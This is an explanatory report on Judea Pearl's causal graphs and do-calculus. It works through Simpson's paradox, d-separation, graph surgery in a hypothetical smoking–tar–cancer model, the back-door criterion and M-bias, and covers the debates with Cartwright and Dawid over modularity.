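# Causal graphs and do-calculus: how Pearl's framework works and what it cannot easily represent

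## Causal questions, structural equations and graphs

Causal graphs are diagrams in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, built a mathematical theory of cause and effect around them, and epidemiologists, statisticians and social scientists have since adopted it. Its main use is to work out what an action would do when nobody has run the experiment. The theory also includes structural equations, which describe how each variable gets its value, and the do-calculus, three rules that, when the graph allows it, turn questions about interventions into questions about data.

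### Why correlation is not enough

The difficulty of inferring causes from data goes beyond the familiar warning that correlation is not causation. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) illustrates this with an example of 700 patients, half of whom chose to take a new drug.

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 81 of 87 recovered (93%) | 234 of 270 recovered (87%) |
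| Women | 192 of 263 recovered (73%) | 55 of 80 recovered (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 recovered (78%) | 289 of 350 recovered (83%) |

Drug takers did better among the men and better among the women, yet worse overall. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It happens here because 77% of the women took the drug, against 24% of the men, and women recovered less often with or without it. The bottom row therefore compares a mostly female group that took the drug with a mostly male group that didn't. If estrogen hinders recovery, sex influences both who takes the drug and who recovers, so the separate rows for men and women correctly show that the drug helps.

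The same numbers can describe a different situation. In this version, the two column headings are swapped, so that the 83% belongs to the patients who took the drug, and the first two rows stand for low and high blood pressure at the end of the study. The drug works by lowering blood pressure but also has a toxic effect. Comparing patients with equal blood pressure removes the benefit and leaves only the toxic effect. The bottom row is now the right one to use, and a doctor should prescribe the drug.

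The numbers alone cannot distinguish the two cases, and a larger sample would not help. Pearl (2009) explains why in *Causal inference in statistics*. A probability distribution describes a population under fixed conditions, and the laws of probability do not determine how the distribution would change if somebody changed those conditions. Ordinary probability notation can express that symptoms and diseases are dependent, but not that symptoms do not cause diseases. Every causal conclusion therefore needs at least one causal assumption that observational data cannot test. In the first drug story, one such assumption is that taking a drug does not change a patient's sex, which nobody would dispute but which does not come from the table.

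Questions about causes also differ among themselves. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, sort them into three kinds:

- **Association:** what does a symptom indicate about a disease? The notation is P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where X happens to be x.
- **Intervention:** if I take an aspirin, will my headache go? The notation is P(y | do(x)), where do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it.
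- **Counterfactual:** was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? The question concerns what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen.

Interventions and counterfactuals are easy to confuse. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, distinguish them with a bet that pays $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly. Intervening to call heads rather than tails has no effect on expected winnings, because either call wins half the time. The counterfactual concerns a player who has already called heads and lost. The coin showed tails, so calling tails would have won that player $10,000.

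Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all causal models, complete knowledge of the associations does not determine the effects of interventions, and complete knowledge of those effects does not determine the counterfactuals. According to Pearl's short note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a randomised trial or an analysis that starts from a causal graph can answer an interventional question, but a counterfactual question requires the structural equations, or at least some of their properties.

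### Structural causal models and their graphs

A structural causal model describes the process that generates the data. Bareinboim and colleagues define it as having four parts: the variables under study, background variables whose causes lie outside the model, a function for each variable under study, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function returns its variable's value from some of the other variables under study and some of the background variables. All the randomness comes from the background variables, because once their values are fixed, the functions determine everything else.

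Take the first drug story, with S for sex, X for taking the drug and Y for recovery. The model is

$$S = f_S(U_S), \qquad X = f_X(S, U_X), \qquad Y = f_Y(S, X, U_Y)$$

where each U is an error term, standing for every influence on that variable which the model leaves out. The equals sign means "is determined by". In algebra one may rearrange an equation freely, and a rearranged version of the third line would give sex as a function of recovery, which as a causal statement is absurd. Error terms also differ from the residuals of a regression. A residual is uncorrelated with the regressors by construction, whereas an error term stands for real things such as genes or income, and whether these are related to the treatment is a question of fact.

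The graph has a point for each variable under study and an arrow into it from every other such variable that appears in its function. The first story gives S → X, S → Y and X → Y. The second, with B for blood pressure, gives X → B, B → Y and X → Y. The two graphs differ only in the direction of the arrow between the drug and the third variable, and that direction determines which row of the table to believe. Both are directed acyclic graphs, or DAGs, meaning that no route along the arrows leads back to where it started. In a DAG, a variable's parents are its direct causes, and its descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

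The graph shows each variable's direct causes but omits the functions. This is useful because people often know that one thing influences another without knowing by how much. As Pearl stresses in the 2009 survey, an arrow only allows for an influence, which may turn out to be zero. The substantive assumptions are in the missing arrows, which rule out direct influences.

Writers disagree about how broadly to define "structural causal model". *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) makes independent error terms part of the definition, while Bareinboim and colleagues let the background variables depend on one another. Wang and colleagues point out that Pearl has used the term both ways. Because the difference has consequences, this report calls the narrower kind the independent-errors model.

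*A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a complete model small enough to work through by hand. X is a diet, Z is body mass index and Y is cholesterol. Each is 0 or 1, with 1 meaning "high" for Z and Y. X equals its error term. Z equals X, except that it takes the opposite value when its own error term is 1, and Y behaves in the same way. The three errors are independent and equal 1 with probabilities 0.2 for X, 0.4 for Z and 0.3 for Y. Investigators almost never know a real system in this detail, but the example helps check what the definitions mean.

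The combination of equations and arrows is about a century old. The geneticist Sewall Wright published his path diagrams in 1921, drawing arrows beside linear equations because the equations alone had no direction. His method needed correlation coefficients, and the historical study *Wright's path analysis* argues that its arrival two decades after Galton and Pearson's discovery of correlation was no coincidence. In economics, Trygve Haavelmo took the decisive step in 1943. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, credits him as the first to see that economic models could guide policy. *Causal analysis after Haavelmo*, which is more critical of relying on DAGs alone, identifies his contribution as defining causal quantities through hypothetical models, where some inputs vary while the others stay fixed. The probability theory of DAGs developed separately, through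 Pearl's work in the 1980s on Bayesian networks, which use a graph to encode independences and need not be causal. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, combined these approaches. He replaced Wright's linear equations with functions of any form and used the graph to decide which effects an investigator can compute without an experiment.

### From the graph to the data

In an independent-errors model with an acyclic graph, the joint distribution splits into one factor for each variable, namely its probability given its parents:

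$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid pa_i)$$

Here $pa_i$ stands for the values of the parents of $V_i$. For the first drug story, the product is P(s) P(x | s) P(y | s, x). The probability that a patient is a woman who took the drug and recovered is then 343/700 × 263/343 × 192/263 = 192/700, which matches the table. This match is guaranteed, because when arrows join every pair of variables, the factorisation is just the chain rule of probability and fits any data. The blood-pressure story factorises as P(x) P(b | x) P(y | x, b), which also fits any data. This is the formal reason why we could not use the table to choose between the stories.

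Missing arrows reduce how many numbers are needed to specify a distribution. Pearl and colleagues consider a chain of four yes-or-no variables, clouds → rain → wet pavement → slippery pavement. An arbitrary distribution over four such variables takes 15 numbers to specify, but the chain takes only 7, one for clouds and two for each of the others. The chain is also easier to estimate from limited data. With 45 observations, the 16 possible combinations would get about three cases each, far too few for decent estimates. Each factor of the chain involves at most two variables, so it divides the same 45 cases into only two or four groups.

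The saving comes from independences that the missing arrows imply, and d-separation (the d stands for "directional") is the graphical test for finding them. The test follows paths, which are sequences of variables joined by arrows pointing in either direction. The result depends on how a path runs through each variable and on the effect of conditioning on that variable, which means looking only at cases where it has the same value.

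In a **chain**, A → B → C, conditioning on B removes the dependence between A and C. In an example from Pearl and colleagues, runners' working hours influence their training hours, which influence their finishing times. Runners who work longer train less, so working hours predict finishing time. Among runners who all train ten hours a week, working hours no longer predict finishing time. Someone who works late and still trains ten hours must have an unusual error term in the training equation, but neither that error nor working hours enter the equation for finishing time. The argument fails if the error terms of the different equations are related.

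A **fork**, A ← B → C, has a common cause in the middle, and conditioning on it again removes the dependence between A and C. In Yang and Bareinboim's model, diet is a common cause of body mass index and cholesterol. Their probabilities imply that 41% of people with a high body mass index have high cholesterol, compared with 36% of the rest, even though neither variable influences the other. The difference disappears among people on the same diet. On diet 1, 70% have high cholesterol whatever their body mass index, and on diet 0, 30% do.

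With a **collider**, A → B ← C, the pattern is reversed. The two causes start out independent, and conditioning on their common effect makes them dependent. If two fair coins are tossed and a bell rings whenever at least one lands heads, the coins are independent of each other. But among the tosses on which the bell rings, heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads are equally likely, so the first coin shows heads with probability 2/3. That probability falls to 1/2 if the second coin is known to show heads, and rises to 1 if the second shows tails. The dependence comes entirely from excluding the tosses on which both coins landed tails.

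The same effect occurs outside games of chance, where it is called Berkson's paradox. If a college gives scholarships for musical talent or for high grades, and the two are unrelated among students at large, then a scholarship holder with no musical talent very probably has high grades. Conditioning on a descendant of the collider has the same effect, but weaker. Suppose that nobody hears the bell directly, and a witness reports every ring but also reports half of the silences as rings. Given a report of ringing, the probability that the first coin shows heads is 4/7, and it drops to 1/2 once the second coin is known to be heads. Many people find these results surprising, which Pearl and colleagues attribute to a habit of assuming that two dependent things must either influence each other or share a cause.

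The general definition puts the three cases together. Let C be the set of variables on which one conditions. C blocks a path if the path contains

1. a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in C, or
2. a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in C.

A set C d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them, because any open path lets dependence through. One blockage is enough to close a path. In the graph A → K ← B → D, A and D are independent because the collider K blocks the only path between them. Conditioning on K opens the path, and conditioning on B as well closes it again, since B is the middle of a fork. If A and D also had a common cause T, every set that separates them would have to include T.

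The **Markov condition** holds when every d-separation in the graph corresponds to an independence in the data distribution. It is a theorem for acyclic models with independent errors, but must be assumed for other models. Checking it is also the main way to test a graph against observational data. If two variables remain dependent given a set that d-separates them, the graph is wrong somewhere.

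**Faithfulness** is the converse, that every independence in the distribution appears as a d-separation in the graph. This extra assumption fails when, for instance, two causal paths cancel exactly, as in an example from *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026).

### Hidden causes, potential outcomes and identifiability

Few studies measure every common cause, so causal graphs use a **bidirected edge**, X ↔ Y, to mark an unobserved one. Yang and Bareinboim draw it when the functions for X and Y share a background variable, or when their separate background variables are correlated. For d-separation, it behaves like a fork, X ← U → Y, where U cannot be conditioned on. Leaving out the bidirected edge between a drug and recovery is also an assumption, namely that no unrecorded factor, such as income, affects both.

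Much of statistics uses another notation for causal effects, which goes back to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomised experiments and was later extended to observational studies by Donald Rubin. The **potential outcome** Y(x) is the value that Y would take for a given unit, such as a patient, if X were set to x. We can derive it from a structural causal model by replacing the equation for X with the constant x, keeping the unit's own background values, and solving for Y. The distribution of Y(x) over a population is P(y | do(x)).

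Potential outcomes can also express statements that do-notation cannot, because they can combine what did happen with what would have happened. In the diet model, setting X to 1 for everybody gives high cholesterol with probability 0.7. But a person who followed diet 0 and had low cholesterol must have had a cholesterol error of 0, so their cholesterol would certainly have been high under diet 1. This calculation requires knowing the function exactly, and data on real people never include both Y(0) and Y(1) for the same person.

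**Positivity** requires that every combination of observed values has a probability above zero. If no woman had taken the drug, the table would contain no information about how women fare on it, and no graph could supply it. Some authors, such as Baishya and Srinivasan (2025) in *An Introduction to Causal Modelling*, require only that within each group of comparable people every treatment has a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

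Most of the theory depends on the last definition. A causal quantity is **identifiable** if the graph and the available distributions determine it uniquely. This means that any two models that fit the graph and generate the same distributions must agree on the quantity. Pearl's 1995 definition considers only models with positive distributions. To show that an effect is not identifiable, it is therefore enough to find two such models that disagree on it.

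For example, suppose a graph has both an arrow X → Y and a bidirected edge X ↔ Y, and let U be a hidden fair coin. In one model, X equals U, and Y equals X except for a random error in 10% of cases. In the other, X also equals U, but Y equals U with the same 10% error rate, and X has no effect on Y. Both models produce the same distribution of data, with X and Y each equal to 1 half the time and agreeing in 90% of cases, so no sample, however large, can distinguish them. Yet setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.9 in the first model and 0.5 in the second. If the investigator has grounds for removing the bidirected edge, the second model no longer fits the graph, and the probability must be 0.9.

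## What the do-operator does to a model

The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x, as for a potential outcome, and leaves the other equations and the distribution of the error terms unchanged. Solving the modified model gives the effect of the intervention. On the graph, the replacement removes the arrows into X, because nothing inside the model determines X any longer. The arrows out of X stay, since other variables still respond to it. Modifying the graph in this way is often called graph surgery.

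### A worked example: smoking, tar and cancer

Pearl illustrated the 1995 theory with a story about smoking, in which tar in the lungs causes cancer and a genotype both causes cancer and makes people crave nicotine. The numbers that follow are hypothetical. U is 1 for people who carry the genotype, X is 1 for smokers, M is 1 for people with tar in their lungs, and Y is 1 for people who get cancer. With ε for the error terms, which are independent of one another and of U, the equations are

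$$X = f_X(U, \varepsilon_X), \qquad M = f_M(X, \varepsilon_M), \qquad Y = f_Y(M, U, \varepsilon_Y)$$

and the graph has the arrows U → X, X → M, M → Y and U → Y. The probabilities are:

- U is a fair coin, so half the population carries the genotype.
- 80% of carriers smoke, and 20% of the others.
- 90% of smokers have tar in their lungs, and 10% of non-smokers.
- The probability of cancer is 0.1 + 0.3M + 0.4U, which runs from 0.1 with neither tar nor the genotype to 0.8 with both.

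Start with what an observer would see. Among 1,000 people there are 500 carriers, of whom 400 smoke, and 500 non-carriers, of whom 100 smoke. So 80% of smokers carry the genotype, against 20% of non-smokers. Putting these shares into the formula for cancer gives

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1) = 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.69$$
$$P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}0) = 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.21$$

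a difference of 0.48.

Now suppose that somebody makes the whole population smoke. The equation for X becomes X = 1 and the arrow U → X disappears. The smokers are now everybody, and half of everybody carries the genotype. Making nobody smoke works in the same way, with X = 0:

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}1)) = 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.57$$
$$P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}0)) = 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.33$$

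The difference is 0.24, half the observed difference. Only the last term has changed. In the observed difference, tar contributes 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.24 and the genotype contributes 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.24. The surgery removes the genotype's contribution because it stops the genotype from influencing who smokes.

Seeing a variable's value and setting it can lead to the same probability. The probability of tar is 0.9 both for people who happen to smoke and for people who are made to smoke. In the 2009 survey, Pearl derives this kind of equality from two assumptions. Here, they are that tar (M) depends only on smoking (X) and its own error term, and that this error term is independent of X. Both assumptions hold for tar but fail for cancer, because the genotype influences both cancer and smoking.

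An intervention on a variable also leaves that variable's causes unchanged, because it can change only the variable's descendants. In this population, 45% of people get cancer and 77% of those are smokers, so learning that a person has cancer raises the probability that they smoke from 0.5 to 0.77. Causing the cancer from outside, do(Y = 1), would leave that probability at 0.5.

### The truncated factorisation

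There is a shortcut that avoids solving equations. Before the intervention, the joint distribution in the example is the product P(u) P(x | u) P(m | x) P(y | m, u). The intervention makes the factor P(x | u) obsolete, so drop it and put the chosen value of x into the rest. For any acyclic model with independent errors,

$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n \mid do(x)) = \prod_{i:\, V_i \neq X} P(v_i \mid pa_i)$$

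for all combinations of values in which X = x, and zero for all others. This is the truncated factorisation. Setting several variables at once drops one factor for each of them. To get the probability of cancer, add up the remaining product over everything else, which in the example means four combinations of genotype and tar:

| Genotype | Tar | Probability of cancer | Share among observed smokers | Share if everyone smokes |
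|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |

Weighting the cancer probabilities by the fourth column gives 0.69 again, and weighting them by the last column gives 0.57. The last column uses only probabilities from the undisturbed population, so an investigator who had recorded the genotype could adjust for U and compute the effect of smoking without an experiment. If nobody has recorded the genotype, the formula is still true, but two of its factors are unknown.

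Pearl credits Robert Strotz and Herman Wold with first proposing, in 1960, that an intervention amounts to "wiping out" an equation. James Robins developed a related model in 1986 using event trees, and the truncated factorisation follows from his G-computation formula, now usually called the g-formula. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines published the factorisation in 1993 as the Manipulation Theorem, and reported that Stephen Fienberg had independently conjectured it in a seminar two years earlier. Pearl wrote set(x) in 1995, before do(x) became standard.

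### Modularity

All of these calculations take probabilities from a population without any intervention and apply them to one in which everybody smokes. This relies on modularity, the assumption that one mechanism can be replaced without changing the others. Here it means that people who smoke only because of the intervention get tar in their lungs as often as people who chose to smoke, and that the tar is equally dangerous to both groups. Observational data cannot confirm this because everyone in the data chose whether to smoke.

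Every approach needs an assumption of this kind. Wang and colleagues point out that the potential-outcome approach relies on consistency, the assumption that a person who actually received treatment x has the outcome Y(x). Both assumptions presuppose that "set X to x" describes one definite change, which is doubtful for a variable as coarse as obesity.

Modularity also limits what counts as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention on A as a "surgical" change, one that can change B only through A. Suppose a drug is useless, but patients recover faster because a doctor is giving them something. Giving them the drug is then not a surgical change to the amount in their bodies, because it also affects recovery by another route. The change doesn't have to be one that people can make. The moon's gravity causes the tides even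 though nobody can adjust it.

In *Modularity*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2001) argues that many causal systems are not modular. She describes a toaster in which a lever pushes the toast rack open and also breaks the heating circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever and must move exactly as it does, so no separate cause could move the rack alone, yet the lever plainly causes the rack to move. Cartwright does not count the bolt as a separate cause, because it is part of what makes this machine the machine it is. She holds that a question about levers and racks in general, with no particular design in view, has no answer. She also imagines a bomb that cannot be defused, and a device sealed in a vacuum so that nobody can reach one step of its mechanism without affecting all of them. If causation requires modularity, then either such devices are impossible or their steps do not cause one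 another, and she finds both conclusions odd.

Cartwright's toaster example is a better argument against some of her opponents than against Pearl. She distinguishes two claims called modularity. The first, which she targets in 2001, is that each variable has a cause of its own that can vary it independently of the rest. The second, which is Pearl's, is that there could be another system in which the law for one variable is different and all the other laws are the same. Unbolting the toaster's rack and clamping it shut arguably produces such a system, since the lever still moves as before. Cartwright says she sees no grounds for assuming that such a system is always possible, but the toaster example does not show that it is sometimes impossible.

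Cartwright's later example of a carburettor is more of a problem for Pearl. The geometry of its chamber appears in several of the laws that govern the flow of fuel and air, so an engineer who alters the chamber to change one law changes others too. Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, replies that an intervention overrides an equation and leaves its parameters alone. Two falling objects have accelerations a₁ = g and a₂ = g, and nobody can change g for only one of them. But anyone can catch the first object, adding a force that cancels gravity. Then a₁ = 0, while g keeps its value and the second object keeps falling. Similarly, a flow regulator could fix the flow of fuel without altering the chamber. Pearl says he has yet to see an economic system that is not modular in this sense.

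Pearl also separates the definition of an effect from the means of producing it. No law or campaign can stop people from smoking, but "the effect of smoking on cancer" still means something, and feasible experiments may reveal it indirectly. This seems right about the definition, but it doesn't show that the remaining equations would hold if someone did intervene. Pearl grants that it is a separate question whether the defined quantity matches any change people can actually make.

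Cartwright objects that real policies rarely make a "precise incision" and tend to change other things as well. Pearl replies that a model can represent a messy policy as several changes at once. For example, if a campaign cuts smoking to 20% among both carriers and non-carriers, the share of people with tar in their lungs falls from 50% to 26%, and the cancer rate falls from 0.45 to 0.378. If the campaign also moves the remaining smokers to filtered cigarettes, so that only 60% of them get tar in their lungs, the equation for M changes too and the cancer rate falls to 0.36. The model can represent both versions if the analyst knows about the filters, but Cartwright's objection covers side effects that nobody foresaw, and the calculus can't help with those.

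Daniel Hausman and James Woodward have tried to show that something like modularity is part of the concept of a cause. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) argue that the Markov condition, read causally, is implicit in the view that people can use causes to manipulate their effects, so anyone who rejects the condition must also reject that view. After criticism from Cartwright, they acknowledged gaps in the argument and rebuilt it in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). In *From metaphysics to method*, Cartwright (2006) still calls the proof invalid and adds that its premise concerns a particular test for causes, not their usefulness for manipulation. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) also finds the argument invalid, and suggests that reformulating modularity would repair it but probably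 yield little new insight.

Cartwright's point about tests has a practical side. Researchers seldom have a way to change X that affects Y by no other route, but they manage without one. In a drug trial, they give the control group a placebo so that psychological effects are about equal in both groups, rather than search for a means of delivery that has no such effects. An experimenter needs to know the size of the effect by other routes, but it doesn't have to be zero. This doesn't undermine the calculation for smoking, but it does mean that modularity is a claim about a particular system, which whoever draws the graph has to defend.

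### Where an arrow gets its causal meaning

The statistician Philip Dawid has a different worry, about how easily people read graphs causally. In *Beware of the DAG!*, Dawid (2010) questions the practice of inferring independences from observational data, drawing a DAG that represents them and then treating its arrows as causes. The independences do not justify that last step. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply only that A and C are independent given B, so data that fit one fit all three. In *What Is a Causal Graph?*, Dawid (2024) compares the arrows of a graph that only represents independences to construction lines in an architect's plan, which help with the drawing but correspond to nothing in the house. Reading the arrows as causes requires an additional assumption, which the drawing itself does not show. Pearl makes it explicitly, by requiring that each variable's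 distribution given its parents stay the same whether the other variables arose naturally or somebody set them.

Dawid instead includes the intervention in the graph, as a variable F_X with an arrow into X. F_X is "idle" when X arises naturally and equals x when someone sets X to x. Because it records which regime is in force, F_X has no probability distribution, but the rules for conditional independence still work with a non-random variable. Causal claims then become claims about independence. X has no effect on Y if the distribution of Y is the same for every value to which someone could set X. If Y is independent of F_X given X, a property called ignorability, it makes no difference to Y how X got its value, so the observed P(y | x) is also the distribution of Y when someone sets X to x.

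In the smoking example, tar is independent of F_X given X, because its probability among smokers is 0.9 in either regime. Cancer is not independent of F_X given X, because its probability among smokers is 0.69 when F_X is idle and 0.57 when somebody sets X to 1. Applying d-separation to the graph gives the same results. X is a collider on the path F_X → X ← U → Y, so conditioning on X opens the path.

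Adding an arrow from F_A into A also distinguishes A → B → C from the other two equivalent graphs, because only in that graph can B and C respond to an intervention on A. A ← B ← C and A ← B → C remain equivalent, so the direction of the arrow between B and C has no causal meaning until B or C also has an intervention variable. If every variable has one, each arrow is causal in Pearl's sense. Dawid cautions against adding all the intervention variables by default, because each adds an assumption that some distribution stays the same across regimes, and that assumption needs a justification.

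Pearl's and Dawid's approaches agree on the effects of interventions. In 1993, Pearl treated interventions as extra variables, which he calls equivalent to deleting equations. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, describes Dawid's framework as compatible with causal graphs in many respects. The two approaches differ over what a model should contain. Dawid sees no use for functions and error terms in questions about interventions, since many different choices of them produce the same distributions in every regime.

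Both approaches still need some assumption about interventions. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) simplifies Dawid's conditions, so that a model with four observed variables and one intervention target needs four conditions instead of six. But it relies on distributional consistency, which says that if X would naturally have taken the value x, setting it to x does not affect the distribution of the other variables. The paper describes this as nearly a tautology, part of what an ideal intervention means. Pearl makes a corresponding assumption for individual cases. Cartwright objects to it in a passage from her 2007 book that Pearl quotes. She argues that governments often adopt a policy to guarantee an outcome that might have happened anyway, and that the policy may still change a great deal else.

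## The back-door criterion: choosing what to adjust for

An investigator who has recorded the genotype can compute the effect of smoking by adjusting for it. Most real graphs contain many more variables, and adjusting for the wrong ones can create a bias that wasn't there before. Pearl's back-door criterion is a test for whether a set of variables is safe to use. As Pearl defined it in 1995, a set Z satisfies the criterion for the effect of X on Y if

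1. Z contains no descendant of X, and
2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X.

Such paths are called back-door paths because they enter X from the side of its causes. If both conditions hold, the effect is identifiable and the **adjustment formula** gives it:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\, P(z)$$

The formula takes the probability of Y given X = x within each group of people who share the same z, then averages these probabilities, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. The ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) averages the same probabilities but weights each group by its share of the people with X = x.

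In the smoking example, the only back-door path is X ← U → Y, and U blocks it. Smokers get cancer with probability 0.37 without the genotype and 0.77 with it. Half the population carries the genotype, so the average is 0.57. For non-smokers the two probabilities are 0.13 and 0.53, which average to 0.33. Graph surgery gave the same averages.

The criterion also gives the right answer in both versions of the drug story. When sex influences who takes the drug, adjusting for sex gives a recovery rate of 83% if everybody takes it and 78% if nobody does, almost exactly the reverse of the raw figures. When the third variable is blood pressure at the end of the study, condition 1 rules out adjusting for it. No arrow points into the drug in that graph, so there is no back-door path to block and the raw comparison is correct.

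### Why the formula works

The simplest case has one confounder, with arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. The joint distribution is P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z). Setting X removes the factor P(x | z), which leaves P(z) P(y | x, z), and summing over z gives the adjustment formula.

For larger graphs, start from an identity that holds in any population, including one in which somebody has set X:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P(z \mid do(x))$$

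An intervention on X changes only descendants of X, so condition 1 lets us replace P(z | do(x)) with P(z). Condition 2 lets us replace P(y | do(x), z) with P(y | x, z), which is an instance of rule 2 of the do-calculus. Once Z blocks the back-door paths, any dependence between X and Y within a group runs along the arrows out of X, which the surgery leaves in place.

The parents of X always satisfy the criterion if the investigator has recorded all of them, because every back-door path leaves X through a parent. Other sets may also work. In one of Pearl's examples, the investigator must adjust for a variable that is a common cause of X and Y. That variable is also a collider on a longer back-door path, so adjusting for it opens that path. Adjusting for either of two other variables as well closes the path, and the investigator can choose whichever is cheaper to measure.

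In practice, researchers often adjust for Z by including it in a regression. Perković, Textor and colleagues (2016), in *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes*, show that when all variables are jointly normal, the coefficient on X in this regression is its total effect. They also describe the "Table 2 fallacy", the mistake of reading the other coefficients as total effects too. In the smoking example, regressing cancer on smoking and genotype gives a coefficient of 0.24 on smoking, which is its total effect. The coefficient on genotype is 0.4, but its total effect is 0.544, because carriers also smoke more.

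### Controls that do harm

Adding some variables to a regression makes the estimate worse. These variables are usually called "bad controls", and *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) discusses them. Mediators are the clearest case. Suppose we adjust for tar (M) as well as the genotype. In this example smoking causes cancer only through tar, so among people with the same genotype and the same tar, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to get cancer. The formula therefore gives 0.45 for both, and the estimated effect of smoking disappears.

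Adjusting for a descendant of a mediator also removes part of the effect from the estimate, though less than adjusting for the mediator itself. If a scan for tar is correct in 90% of cases, whether or not tar is present, adjusting for the genotype and the scan result shrinks the estimated effect from 0.24 to about 0.15.

Adjusting for tar without the genotype gives the correct answers, 0.57 and 0.33, but only by coincidence. The adjustment removes tar's contribution of 0.24 and keeps the genotype's contribution, which is also 0.24. If the genotype raised the probability of cancer by 0.2 instead of 0.4, the true effect would still be 0.24, but this adjustment would give 0.12. Adjusting for a set that satisfies the back-door criterion gives the right answer in every model with that graph.

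### Ignorability and the advice to adjust for everything

Researchers who use potential outcomes justify the same formula with an assumption called **conditional ignorability**: among people with the same z, the potential outcome Y(x) is independent of the treatment X that they actually received. The derivation is short:

$$P(Y(x){=}y) = \sum_z P(Y(x){=}y \mid z)\,P(z) = \sum_z P(Y(x){=}y \mid x, z)\,P(z) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

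Ignorability lets us add x to the condition, and consistency lets us replace Y(x) with the observed Y. Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012) prove in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* that the adjustment formula is correct in every structural causal model with a given graph if and only if conditional ignorability holds in every such model.

Wang and colleagues note that ignorability usually concerns one effect, so a researcher can assume it without describing how the rest of the system fits together. But ignorability is a statement about outcomes that nobody observes, and it is often hard to judge directly. The back-door criterion replaces that judgement with a mechanical check on a graph, which the researcher has to draw first.

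Many statisticians working without a graph adjust for everything measured before treatment. Donald Rubin defended this rule by arguing that an assumption typically becomes more acceptable as one conditions on more variables. He was also thinking of randomised trials, which balance all pre-treatment characteristics between the treatment groups. After Rubin published an article on this approach in 2007, the epidemiologist Ian Shrier objected in a letter, Rubin replied, and Pearl wrote a letter too, *Remarks on the method of propensity score* (2009).

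The objection rests on a graph shaped like the letter M:

$$X \leftarrow U_1 \rightarrow C \leftarrow U_2 \rightarrow Y$$

There may also be an arrow X → Y. In an example Pearl took from Rubin, X is smoking, Y is lung cancer and C is whether a person wears a seat belt. U₁ and U₂ could be the person's unrecorded attitudes to social norms and to health and safety, respectively. C is a collider, so it already blocks the only back-door path, and the raw comparison of smokers with non-smokers is correct. Adjusting for C opens the path and introduces **M-bias** into the estimate, even though C comes before treatment.

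Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, construct a deliberately extreme case. U₁ equals 1 with probability 0.6 and U₂ with probability 0.4, and C is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. People with U₁ = 1 take the treatment with probability 0.9, and others with probability 0.1. If U₂ = 0, the treatment raises the probability of Y = 1 from 0.1 to 0.9. If U₂ = 1, it lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1. The true average effect is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the raw comparison recovers it. The comparison within levels of C does not:

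| | Share of population | P(Y = 1), treated | P(Y = 1), untreated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.52 | 0.862 | 0.740 | 0.122 |
| C = 0 | 0.48 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0 |

Averaging the differences gives 0.064, so adjustment has removed 60% of the effect. (Gorbach and colleagues print both effects with a minus sign, but their probabilities give positive values.) This happens because conditioning on C makes U₁ and U₂ associated. When C = 1, 95% of treated people have U₂ = 0 and stand to benefit from the treatment, compared with 20% of untreated people. In this example, ignorability holds with no covariates but fails given C, so conditioning on more variables can make the assumption false.

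Choosing whom to study can introduce the same bias. Gorbach and colleagues cite research on whether very preterm birth affects a child's risk of type 1 diabetes. The research included only children of non-diabetic mothers. A mother's social circumstances may influence both preterm birth and her own diabetes, while her genes may influence both her diabetes and her child's. Her diabetes would then be a collider, and restricting the study to non-diabetic mothers would condition on it.

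### How large is M-bias?

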